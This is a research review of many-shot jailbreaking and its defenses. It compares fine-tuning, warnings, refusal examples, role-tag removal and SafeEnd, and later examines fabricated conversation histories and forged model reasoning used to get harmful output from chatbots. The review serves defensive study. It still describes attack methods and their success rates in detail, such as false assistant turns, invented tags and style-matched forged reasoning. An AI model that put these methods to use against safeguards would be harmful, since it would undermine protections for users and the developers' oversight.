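Here "steepness" is the slope without its minus sign. With real tags, the intercept of 1.25 and steepness of 0.029 give 2^8.6, or about 390 shots. With invented tags, 1.26 and 0.033 give 2^7.9, or about 235 shots. The projection of 256 shots lies between these two estimates.

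The level of 1.0 is a weak basis for the estimate, though. The judges approved about 94% of the untuned model's replies at 4 shots, but they also approved 92% to 95% with no examples, so the few failures at 4 shots are little evidence of where the attack begins to work.

A better reference point is the level at which the attack clearly succeeded. At 48 shots with real tags, the untuned model's line had dropped to about 0.76, and nearly half of its replies were bad. By the same formula, the tuned model would reach 0.76 at about 2¹⁷ (130,000) shots, or some 16 million tokens at 125 tokens per shot. A line fitted to 48 shots is unreliable that far out, but the calculation shows that the estimated number of shots needed to break the tuned model can range from hundreds to more than a hundred thousand, depending on what counts as failure.

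### The model's real context window

Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but published specifications list a much longer one. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a window of up to 128,000 tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's specifications, lists the same length for the 8-billion-parameter version, as does NVIDIA (2024) in its entry for the exact model they tested.

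The smaller number may have come from at least two places. Llama 3 8B, the model's predecessor, had a window of about 8,000 tokens, according to Gradient, which made a version with a longer window. The software package described in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* supports 128,000 tokens but defaults to 8,192. Neither is confirmed as the source of the mistake.

The projected failure at 32,000 tokens falls about a quarter of the way into the correct window, so an attacker would not need a model with a longer one. At 125 tokens per shot, the full window holds about 1,000 shots. If the fitted line held that far, it would be at about 0.96, where the untuned model's line was at 4 shots. On these numbers, the tuned model would remain fairly safe even with a full window, despite the error.

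The error matters more for what the experiment measured. The pair call 48 shots the longest attack that can reliably fit in the context window, but 48 shots fill about 6% of it. They could have tested the same model at 256 shots, or at several hundred more, to see whether the curve stayed flat.

They acknowledge that the curves might start to fall at lengths they did not test, but point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope as the number of shots rose into the hundreds. Those models had not been through this training, however, and a model that has learned to refuse after 8 to 65 examples may well behave differently after 300. The pair also suggest that training on longer attacks would fix a late decline if one appeared. That is plausible, and the real context window leaves plenty of room to try it.

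### Why the result differs from Anthropic's

The two supervised experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Private Anthropic model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Shots in the training attacks | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Longest attack in the tests | 30 shots | 48 shots |
| Amount of training | Up to 1.07 billion tokens | At most 33 million tokens |
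| Attacks with invented tags | None described | Half of the attacks |
| Effect on the exponent | Largely unchanged | Removed or reversed on three sets, halved on one |

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the invented tags, and the idea has some support. A model that sees only real tags in training could learn to react to that format alone. If the tags keep changing, the model has to recognize the pattern of harmful answers in any format.

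Anil and colleagues found signs that models can recognize the user and assistant roles when the format changes. They replaced the user and assistant tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and tracked the model's internal activity. Over the first few examples, the model's representation of each word came to resemble that of the role the word stood for. When they swapped the tags, translated them or used "Question" and "Answer" instead, the attack seemed to get stronger and the slope stayed about the same.

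Other results in the 2025 paper count against the explanation. On the three sets of harmful questions, the untuned Llama model already gave appropriate replies 99% to 100% of the time at the longest attacks with invented tags. Because it already refused almost all of these attacks, it can't have learned much from the invented-tag examples of harmful questions. It could have learned more from the Insults examples, because invented-tag attacks on that set worked more than half the time.

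In a less directly relevant experiment in the same paper, the pair tried to mark every token with its author by adding a "user" or "assistant" signal to the model's internal activity. They tried many layers and strengths and several kinds of signal, with and without further training, but nothing reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one variant, the model learned to perfectly identify the tokens marked as the assistant's, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks at all.

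The direct test would repeat the training with real tags only and compare the slopes. The paper reports no such run, so the tags remain a possible cause.

The length of the training attacks looks like a more likely explanation. Nearly all of the 2025 tests used numbers of shots that were included in training, whereas Anthropic tested with up to three times as many shots as in training. A flat line up to 48 shots could mean that the model learned to refuse only at the lengths it was trained on and would comply with longer attacks.

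However, this cannot be the whole explanation. If training on attacks of a given length were enough to flatten the curve at that length, Anthropic's curves should have flattened up to 10 shots and fallen only after that, but Anthropic reported a largely unchanged exponent over its full range of 1 to 30 shots. Attacks of 10 shots or fewer may instead be too weak to train on. At 8 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to at most about 1% of policy-breaking requests, so a similar model would already refuse most such training prompts. Longer attacks do succeed, so they would give the training failures to correct. This would explain both results, but confirming it would require an experiment that varied only the length of the training attacks.

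Model size may also matter. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples in the prompt, which would make their curves harder to flatten. Arora and colleagues found that heavy training weakened this kind of learning in their small artificial models, but larger models needed more training. The 2025 paper used a small model, with 8 billion weights, and doesn't show that 4,000 examples would flatten the curve of one many times its size.

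The two models also responded differently to changes in the tags before any targeted training. Changing the tags did not alter the slope for Anthropic's model and seemed to help the attacker, but invented tags flattened the slope for the untuned Llama model on all three sets of harmful questions. The two models may therefore also respond differently to the same training.

The experiments may also have started from different stages of safety training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already gone through Meta's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), and it refused nearly all the test questions when asked them without examples. Anthropic's targeted RL started from a copy of its model that had not yet been through RL. The 2025 recipe may therefore depend on starting from a model that already refuses well. The paper suggests that developers build the recipe into their safety training,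 but it tests the recipe only on a model that had finished that training.

Of these explanations, longer training attacks and a smaller model fit the evidence best. If the longer attacks are the cause, developers of large models could copy the method by training on attacks of 50 shots or more. But the method may fail on the models that companies most need to protect if it worked because the model was small.

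### Later work on training against many-shot attacks

There seems to be no published replication of the 2025 result, on the same model or a larger one. A replication would not be expensive by the standards of the field, since the model is public and the training set is small. Testing the tuned model at 256, 512 and 1,000 shots would also check the projection directly.

The method is attractive for open-weight models because the training worked without stripping role tags, a step developers can't count on other people to take when running their models. But Ackerman and Panickssery note that anyone who downloads such a model can undo its safety training with further fine-tuning.

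Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the most similar experiment at longer lengths in *LongSafety*. They fine-tuned six small models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on safety examples of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them at 32,000, the length at which the Harmful1 defense starts to fail in the 2025 projection. Their material includes many-shot dialogues. The test asks the model to choose among four written answers and measures how often it recognizes harm and picks the safe one. It does not measure how the probability of a harmful reply changes as examples are added, so it cannot show whether the many-shot curve stays flat at that length.

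## Whether models still learn from benign examples after this training

In-context learning makes many-shot attacks work, and it also lets people teach a model a new task without retraining it. If a model learns from harmful and harmless examples in the same way, training that flattens the many-shot curve could also make the model worse at following useful examples. Both experiments described so far included checks for this, which showed little damage but were narrow.

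### Why the two kinds of learning may share a mechanism

Anil and colleagues found that results on six benign tests, covering logic, common sense and trivia, followed the same kind of power law as the harmful behaviors. They ran these tests on the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0, so the pattern was there before any training as an assistant. They write that if the same internal circuits drive both patterns, it may be hard to protect a model without weakening its general ability to learn from examples.

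They also asked whether a power law would arise naturally in a model like this, using a simplified picture based on induction heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. An induction head is an attention head that copies earlier patterns. When a word comes up again, it finds what followed that word last time and makes the same continuation more likely.

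In the simplified model, earlier layers condense each example into a list of numbers, a vector v. A single head then averages the vectors of all *n* examples, and the rest of the model uses only that average, h, to answer the final question. Plain copying is a special case. Because the examples are a random sample, h differs from the long-run average of all possible examples by some random error. That error has two effects on the probability of the expected answer:

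- The part proportional to the error cancels out on average, because the errors have a mean of zero.
- The part proportional to the squared error does not cancel, and the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The average probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1:

average probability(n) ≈ limit + c/n

Here c is a constant, which is negative when examples help. If the probability is 0.10 short of its limit after 10 examples, it is 0.05 short after 20 and 0.01 short after 100. The NLL follows the same law as long as the limit is above zero. Anil and colleagues found a second mechanism that gives the same exponent. An attention head usually gives some attention to the start-of-text marker, and that share also shrinks roughly as 1/n.

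This derivation doesn't depend on what the examples are about, so in a model built this way, a harmful pattern and a translation exercise would follow the same law. The team left it to later work to test whether real models behave like this, and some of their own results don't fit. The simplified model gives an exponent of 1 at every size, but the larger Claude models had larger exponents. Similar curves are also weak evidence of a shared cause, since Arora and colleagues found that several formulas fit such data about equally well.

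Later work suggests that copying is the less important mechanism for learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt switched off each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Switching off function-vector heads cut accuracy sharply. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as little harm as switching off random heads.

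This fits the averaging in Anthropic's simplified model better than it fits copying. The study used only ordinary tasks, so it does not show whether harmful examples act through the same heads. A direct test would be to switch off the heads that a many-shot attack depends on and measure how much less the model learns from benign examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to block attacks by adding signals to the model's internal activity. Without further training, every version they tried was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to also disturb normal in-context processing. This is some evidence that the attacks and normal in-context processing overlap, but it is only suggestive, because a crude enough change to a model's activity will disturb many things at once.

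*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* also provides evidence against a complete overlap. It found that prompt length mattered more than whether the contents were harmful, so part of the weakness may not come from learning a harmful pattern.

### How much models gain from many examples

The potential loss depends on how much people gain by giving a model dozens or hundreds of examples, and that gain can be large. Anil and colleagues cite *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) among several studies in which the benefit often tailed off only after a great many examples.

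*Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) reports results on GeoQuery, a test in which a model turns geography questions into formal database queries. Exact-match accuracy was 21.42% with 10 examples, 35.71% with 20, 63.21% with 100 and 62.50% with 150. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) examined 18 datasets and found that the main difficulty had shifted from choosing the best examples to collecting enough of them. When the available examples did not fill the context window, adding artificially varied ones improved results by 5%.

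However, more examples do not always help. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond about 900 examples. The study also found that three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. *From Few to Many* (2025) reports that on three reasoning tasks a small, well-chosen subset could match or beat the full set of examples.

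The GeoQuery gains came between 10 and 100 examples, the same range in which many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0 began to work. A defense that made models ignore patterns in prompts of that length would therefore also stop them from learning in ways that people use. The harm would be greater if the defense also damaged learning from only a few examples.

### The flat benign curve in Anthropic's experiment

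Anil and colleagues measured the probability of both harmful and harmless answers during their targeted training. After enough supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adding harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely.

The team thinks the examples had little effect because the model already gave harmless answers without them, since the training had rewarded such answers to every kind of prompt. On this explanation, the result doesn't show the feared side effect, that the model has stopped learning from its prompt.

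In the same experiment, harmful examples still raised the probability of a harmful answer about as fast as before the training, which also supports the view that the model kept its general ability to learn from a prompt.

The benign curves after reinforcement learning (RL) are harder to interpret. They also flattened, but the NLL of the harmless answers rose, meaning the model became less likely to give them. The team suggests that RL shifted the model's answering style away from that of the test set. If so, the model could still be answering well in other words, but this measurement can't confirm that.

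None of these curves shows whether the trained model could learn an unfamiliar task, because the harmless examples were ordinary helpful answers and refusals, which the model had seen in training. The six benign tests would have been more informative, but the team reports them only for the base model.

### The parity task and the paired comparisons

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the models on an unfamiliar parity task. Each example is a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by a matching string of 16 "evens" and "odds." The prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples. In early trials, more examples improved performance up to a point, which makes the task a reasonable measure of in-context learning. The tuned and untuned models performed almost identically.

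This training, unlike Anthropic's, flattened most of the harmful curves. If that had required weakening in-context learning in general, parity scores should have fallen too. The model more likely learned to recognize and reject certain kinds of pattern while keeping its ability to pick up patterns.

The training data included number-sequence tasks to protect the model's ability to learn from benign examples, and parity is a different but similar task. The paper does not report training without the number tasks, so it is unclear whether they were necessary. Success on strings of digits also does not guarantee success on GeoQuery or translation, where the examples are long and varied. The experiment used only one model, with 8 billion weights.

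Other tests found little or no loss. On MT-Bench, which scores short two-turn conversations out of ten, the tuned model averaged 7.73 and the untuned model 7.85, a difference that could be due to chance. On OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, the tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the untuned model and at least as many harmful ones.

Long conversations gave a less favorable result. The pair showed two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, a reply from each model and asked which was more appropriate. They showed every pair twice, with the order reversed. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge preferred each model:

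| Earlier conversation | Tuned (Claude) | Untuned (Claude) | Tuned (GPT-4) | Untuned (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all refused (Harmless1) | 48% | 36% | 52% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, all refused (Harmless2) | 67% | 15% | 70% | 11% |
| Unrelated friendly exchanges (Nice) | 23% | 52% | 20% | 59% |
| Real conversations from ChatBot Arena | 22% | 53% | 18% | 53% |

The judges tended to prefer the tuned model's refusals, which addressed the specific request instead of repeating a stock phrase. But they preferred the untuned model's ordinary replies by more than two to one.

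Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style. In their sample replies, the untuned model answers a question about diabetes risk with a numbered list and explanations, while the tuned model gives a short paragraph. Their training set contained everyday conversations, and the model may have picked up their style. Any fine-tuning on the same conversations could have had the same effect, with or without the attacks. They expect a larger and more varied set of conversations to reduce the problem but did not try one.

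When the judges saw one reply at a time, they approved similar shares from both models. Claude approved 88% of the tuned model's ChatBot Arena replies and 93% of the untuned model's, and GPT-4 approved 69% and 78%. Neither gap is statistically significant, but with so few replies the test could easily miss a real decline. GPT-4's figures are compatible with anything from a 21-point loss to a 3-point gain. The paired comparisons are more sensitive and show a real change in long, harmless conversations, but they do not establish that the tuned model learned less from its context.

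### Suppressing only the harmful patterns

Training might stop a model from following harmful patterns while still letting it learn from benign ones, if the model learned to tell them apart by content or by source. Ackerman and Panickssery's main recipe trains the model on both kinds, with refusals after harmful examples and correct answers after number tasks. They also tried a variant that trained the model on the fake assistant's harmful answers as well as on the final refusal, hoping it would better distinguish real from fake assistant text. This flattened the curves very well, and the model still did well on ability tests, but they abandoned the variant because the model might have been learning the harmful behavior.

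Arora and colleagues' experiments on small artificial models suggest why the other half of the data matters. Heavy fine-tuning on one of five tasks weakened the models' ability to learn the other four from examples, although nothing in the data marked those tasks as unwanted. For the largest model, the heaviest fine-tuning run was as large as the original training run, far more than safety training normally uses. Still, the result suggests that a model can lose the ability to learn tasks from examples when its new training data leaves those tasks out.

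Preference training (DPO) did broader damage in the same setting, lowering the probabilities the models gave to correct continuations of every task, including the one it was meant to favor. Arora and colleagues call this a known flaw of DPO, which rewards a wider gap between good and bad replies even if both become less likely.

Ordinary training does not seem to have this effect on real models. The same team found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned from examples better overall than the base version, except on their HarmBench attack set. But many-shot attacks still worked after this training, so the result cannot show how much a successful defense would impair learning from benign examples.

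A 2026 comparison comes closer to realistic use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested two kinds of safety training for multi-turn conversations, MTSA (which uses RL) and MUSE (which uses DPO). On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they cut the success rate of a 32-shot attack on HarmBench from 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%. The same models then took a range of ability tests:

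| Test | No defense | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loong (long inputs) | 28.4 | 25.8 | 26.6 |
| LongBench v2 (long inputs) | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 29.5 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Both methods lowered scores by about two to three points on long inputs and by a similar amount on short questions, and the results on Qwen2.5-7B were much the same. The losses therefore look like a general effect of fine-tuning, with no clear sign that the training especially harms the use of long prompts. But neither long-input score isolates learning from examples. A model could lose much of the improvement seen on GeoQuery between 10 and 100 examples and still drop only a few points on these long-input tests. Running a task like GeoQuery before and after the training would measure the loss directly.

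## Warnings, refusal examples and tag removal as alternatives to training

A company that runs a model can defend it without further training by changing prompts before the model reads them. Researchers have tried to stop many-shot attacks by putting warnings around the user's text, putting examples of refusals before it, and removing role tags from it. Anthropic had more success with warnings than with training in 2024, but it did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary users. Later experiments suggest that added text works best near the end of the prompt and that text at the start loses much of its effect as the prompt grows.

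### Warnings and refusal examples on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested two of these defenses on Claude 2.0 with attacks of 8 to 205 shots. For the cautionary warning defense, they added a paragraph before the attack telling the model that the coming question may be an attempt to trick it and that it can refuse, but also that the question may be harmless. After the attack, they added the line "(Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles.)"

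The in-context defense (ICD), which other researchers had proposed in 2023, puts harmful questions with refusals in front of the attack. The test used 20 of these examples, with refusals written by Claude 2.0 and checked by hand. ICD relies on the same in-context learning as the attack, since the model should learn to refuse from the examples.

At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defense, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warnings. At every attack length, the refusal examples lowered the success rate a little and the warnings kept it low.

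Adding more refusals as attacks get longer might help, but Anil and colleagues consider a defense that has to grow with the attack impractical.

According to the paper's main text, the test questions came from the deception category, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories of policy-breaking requests. The appendix is probably right, because in the team's main experiment the undefended success rate at 205 shots was 72.7% on deception and averaged about 59% over the four categories, which is much closer to the 61% reported for this test.

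The result for warnings is impressive, but the experiment was small. The team tried one wording on one model and did not test the opening paragraph and the closing line separately, so it is unclear which of them caused the effect. They also measured success rates instead of NLLs, so the results don't show whether the warnings lowered the exponent or, like Anthropic's training, only raised the intercept. The paper calls for extensive testing of the trade-off between safety and usefulness but does not include any. A warning that asks the model to be suspicious of every question could plausibly make it refuse more harmless ones.

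### The method in Anthropic's public post

In the public post accompanying the paper, Anil and colleagues credit the drop from 61% to 2% to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". The paper's warning defense has no classification step, because every prompt gets the same warnings. The post probably describes the same experiment, since the figures are identical, and co-author Rylan Schaeffer calls the method simply "prompt modification" in his own summary.

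The post may be referring to a broader system, since it compares the approach to one that Anthropic used for elections, which identified election-related questions and added context to them. A similar system for jailbreaks would use a classifier to pick out suspicious prompts and add warnings only to those. Most ordinary users would be unaffected, but any attack that the classifier missed would reach the model unchanged. The 2% figure doesn't reflect such misses, because every attack in that test carried the warnings. Anthropic also said it had already deployed some mitigations on its systems, but didn't say which.

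### Why position and length matter

Refusal examples placed before an attack also performed poorly in later tests. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, ten refusal examples lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench from 63.5% to 55.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 34.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Both are reductions of about a seventh, close to the reduction on Claude 2.0.

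The same study then tried a single refusal example in three positions on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the attacker's final question | 4.2% | 0.0% |

One refusal at the end of the prompt was far more effective than ten at the start. The team, which calls this defense SafeEnd, argues that many-shot attacks act as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning, which a refusal just before the reply can counteract. A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to recent text, as they do in Crescendo attacks. Either would also explain why Anthropic's warnings, which included a line at the end, did much better than its refusal examples.

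SafeEnd's results need independent confirmation. The paper reports success rates of zero for two multi-turn attacks on all four of its main models, which is unusual for any defense. It is also inconsistent about the undefended rates. The main table gives 63.5% and 39.5% at 32 shots, but the text on longer attacks gives the same figures as the peaks for Llama and Qwen, reached at 64 and 256 shots. With the defense, success rates in that length test stayed at or below about 4% on four models from 32 to 256 shots.

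Refusals in a prompt can also help an attacker. The attack in *PANDAS* (2025) mixes refused questions, each followed by a correction, into its examples of compliance. The study also tested several existing defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, and at least one made many-shot attacks more successful at 128 shots.

Warnings at the start weaken as more text separates them from the request. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B safety instructions in its system prompt, followed by varying amounts of text from free Project Gutenberg e-books and then a jailbreak. With little padding, the instructions worked about as well as the trained defenses in the study. As the padding grew, the model became less safe than it was with the same padding and no instructions. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the model attends less to distant instructions, although that would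 better explain why the instructions stopped helping than why they made the model less safe.

Results are similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. In *MINE* (2026), longer documents raised the success rate of these attacks from 43% to 81% with one kind of warning and from 51% to 80% with another. Repeating the user's task after the document was the most effective of the simple prompt defenses, but on long documents at least a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on average. Text at the end of a prompt may therefore work better in long prompts than text at the start, but still lose some of its effect as length increases.

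### Removing role tags

Stripping the role tags from user text forces an attacker to mark the speakers some other way, for example with a word in brackets.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this by writing their attacks with invented tags. They tried it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after their fine-tuning. The table gives the share of replies to the longest attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

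| Test set | Untuned, real tags | Untuned, tags removed | Tuned, real tags | Tuned, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

On the three sets of harmful questions, removing the tags worked as well as training. On Insults, the model still failed most of the time with the tags removed. Claude approved 27% of its replies and GPT-4 Turbo approved 46%, so the size of the gain depends on the judge. With only 4 insulting examples, removing the tags made no clear difference. Claude's approval rate fell from 58% to 49%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 58% to 60%.

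The tuned model's replies were already close to perfect, so they can't be used to judge whether adding tag removal to training helps. On some sets, the combination gave the harmful answer a slightly higher NLL than training alone did. After the longest Insults attacks, that NLL was about 1.95 with tag removal alone, 2.29 with training alone and 2.45 with both (converted from the paper's logarithmic scale). On Harmful1 the figures were 0.87, 1.07 and 1.07, so tag removal added nothing to training there.

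### Whether a new format weakens the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that tag removal looked better than it should have because their model was small. They write that some of the untuned model's resistance may come from failing to parse the invented tags. A model that can't tell who is speaking in the examples may not recognize them as showing an assistant complying with harmful requests. If this is right, larger models would gain less from tag removal, and training would have a greater advantage.

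The format tests by Anil and colleagues support this suspicion, since new tags moved the intercept in the attacker's favor and left the exponent about the same. They think safety training may not have covered the new formats. An attacker who can't use the real tags could therefore still succeed with a long enough prompt.

Invented tags flattened the untuned Llama model's curve on the harmful questions, but Anil and colleagues tested formats on insults. Results on Ackerman and Panickssery's Insults set, which uses Anthropic's material, agree with Anil and colleagues' finding that changing the format left the exponent about the same. Each doubling of the number of shots cut the untuned Llama model's NLL by about 3% with either real or invented tags. The intercept rose for Llama and fell for Anthropic's model, as one would expect if Anthropic's larger model understood the new format and Llama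 only partly did.

Models may copy insults more easily than compliance with harmful requests, because they can pick up a rude tone without identifying the speaker. The harmful questions would better test whether larger models parse invented tags, but neither study tried them on a large model.

### Prompt changes compared with training

Prompt changes protect a model only when the defender controls its deployment. Someone who downloads an open-weight model writes the whole prompt and can leave out the warning or keep the real tags. The effects of training remain in the downloaded weights, although further fine-tuning can undo them. A business that uses another company's model through an API usually can't retrain it but can add text to every prompt.

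According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defenses, fine-tuning needs a lot of resources up front but adds very little overhead to each request, while other defenses often need extra model calls for every request. Warnings and refusal examples add less overhead than extra calls because they only lengthen the prompt. Anthropic's two warnings total about 70 words, which is negligible next to a 205-shot attack but could be several times the length of an ordinary question.

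The most direct comparison with training comes from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, which tested refusal examples alongside two kinds of multi-turn safety training on Llama 3.1 8B. The extra time per request is for a 64-shot prompt:

| Defense | Many-shot success | Crescendo success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | None |
| Ten refusals in front | 55.0% | 66.0% | About 0.3 seconds per request |
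| MTSA (training with RL) | 28.0% | 34.5% | 5.5 hours of training |
| MUSE (training with DPO) | 25.0% | 31.0% | 4.2 hours of training |
| One refusal at the end (SafeEnd) | 4.2% | 0.0% | About 0.05 seconds per request |

Training beat placing refusal examples before the prompt by a wide margin, and SafeEnd beat both. But the comparison favors SafeEnd, because SafeEnd's developers ran it and neither kind of training they tested targeted many-shot attacks. They didn't test Anthropic's warnings or the fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery, which did target those attacks and would have been a stronger competitor.

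SafeEnd also interfered less with ordinary use than training with MUSE did. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the undefended Llama model refused 9.0%, the model with SafeEnd 9.2%, and the model trained with MUSE 28.0%. However, training does not always increase over-refusal. Ackerman and Panickssery's model refused fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning than before.

Trained defenses can work better than instructions in longer contexts. Lowet and Kurzeja trained small add-ons to a model's weights or internal activity on about 18,000 synthetic documents that showed an AI acting on a set of written principles and contained no jailbreaks. These add-ons kept working as the padding grew longer, and the best version raised the rate of successful defense against Crescendo and a similar multi-turn attack by about 30 percentage points. System prompts did much worse on those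 attacks. But the add-ons also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests, a somewhat larger increase than instructions caused.

Training does not guarantee protection on long inputs, though. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long documents, several defenses that had kept attack success rates near zero on short inputs failed on long ones, where the rates reached 100% in most cases. One of these defenses, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was among the two best on long inputs but still did far worse than on short ones.

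Most of these experiments used attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested prompt defenses against attackers who did adapt, mostly using prompt injections. People in its red-teaming study found 178 successful attacks on a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and 265 on one that marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it. Anthropic's 2% success rate comes from attacks written without the warnings in mind, so an attacker who knew about them could succeed much more often.

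## Training models not to trust fabricated conversation histories

The false replies in a fabricated history usually show the model agreeing to help. Developers have tried to counter them by training models to rank their sources of instruction and to tell real turns from imitations. This training can help when the attacker only types into a chat window. It doesn't help the model detect a false turn that arrives under the real role tags, because nothing in the text distinguishes it from a real one. Only the company running the model can detect that turn, by checking the history before the model reads it.

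### Why a false assistant turn is persuasive

Models learn to treat text differently depending on its role tag. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* describes what usually appears under each tag in chat training. System text is authoritative, and the replies in the training data obey it. User text and tool output come from outside, so they may contain errors, rudeness or harmful requests. Assistant text nearly always shows approved behavior, because that is the text training tries to improve. A model therefore gets little practice at backing away from something the assistant has already said. If the history shows the assistant offering to explain a crime, continuing fits the training pattern better than refusing.

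Many APIs let attackers edit the model's earlier replies because the systems behind them don't store conversations. As Russinovich and Salem (2025) explain in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, the caller has to send the whole history with each request, which makes these systems cheaper to run at scale. The provider's software then puts real assistant tags around whatever replies the caller supplies.

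Someone using an ordinary chat window can fabricate a conversation history only by typing text that looks like earlier turns into a single message. Modern systems mark real turns with special tokens and convert any typed copy of those tokens into ordinary text. The model's input is therefore always different for imitation turns and real ones, and a model could in principle learn to tell them apart.

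### How often fabricated histories work

Russinovich and Salem sent false histories through the interfaces of 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each history contained an assistant reply that discussed a sensitive topic and offered to go further, and the attacker's next message accepted the offer. They tried 11 harmful tasks up to five times each, counted a task as a success if any try worked, and checked the outputs by hand. Only the Llama 2 models resisted, and most tasks succeeded on the first try. The paper doesn't compare these results with direct requests for the same content, so it doesn't show how much the false turn adds.

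Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, first tested whether older models would mistake imitation turns for real ones. In each test, a real exchange was followed by a user message that contained an imitation of a different exchange and asked the model to repeat its last reply. An automated search, without access to the models' real tags, looked for the layout that worked best on each model. With those layouts, eight models repeated the imitated reply instead of the real one in 82% to 99% of tests.

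The team then added a false agreement from the assistant to two existing attacks. One simply ordered the model to ignore its instructions. The other replaced sensitive words in the request with placeholders. The table gives the share of harmful questions that the model did not refuse:

| Model | Order to ignore instructions | With false agreement | Placeholder words | With false agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
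| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 2% | 62% | 75% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| InternLM 7B | 1% | 83% | 95% | 98% |

On the three models in the upper rows, the false agreement did not make the plain order more successful. It mainly strengthened an attack that already worked. The attack combining both tricks succeeded 93% of the time against Llama 2 13B, whose model family had resisted Russinovich and Salem's attack. These rates were measured by searching for refusal phrases, which overstates success. When the team had GPT-4 check for harmful content instead, the rates were lower by less than 15 percentage points, and by under 6 on average.

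Part of the effect comes from the model treating the fabricated text as its own past. Wei and colleagues also gave four small models the same dialogue as an open role-play, telling the model to continue a conversation the user had supplied. Disguising it as history worked better on three of the four. On ChatGLM2 6B, for example, the success rate was 91% with the disguise and 39% without it. InternLM 7B was the exception, with 73% under the disguise and 82% without it. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) likewise found that the same material succeeded more often as alternating turns than as one long user message.

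### Why models treat imitations as their own text

Models seem to identify the speaker largely by the style of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this by forging the private reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. They put a harmful request and fake reasoning that justified it into one user message. They tried 313 requests on six OpenAI models. Standard jailbreaks succeeded on at most 4% of such requests with these models. Forged reasoning succeeded on more than 80% with three of the models and on 17% to 52% with the GPT-5 models.

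Absurd justifications in the forged reasoning, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% success against 63%). Style mattered far more. When another model rephrased the forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's habits of expression, success fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues then studied open-weight models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages placed under different role tags, so that only the tag could explain any difference. The probes gave forged reasoning inside a user message an average 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Attack success rose with this probability, from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

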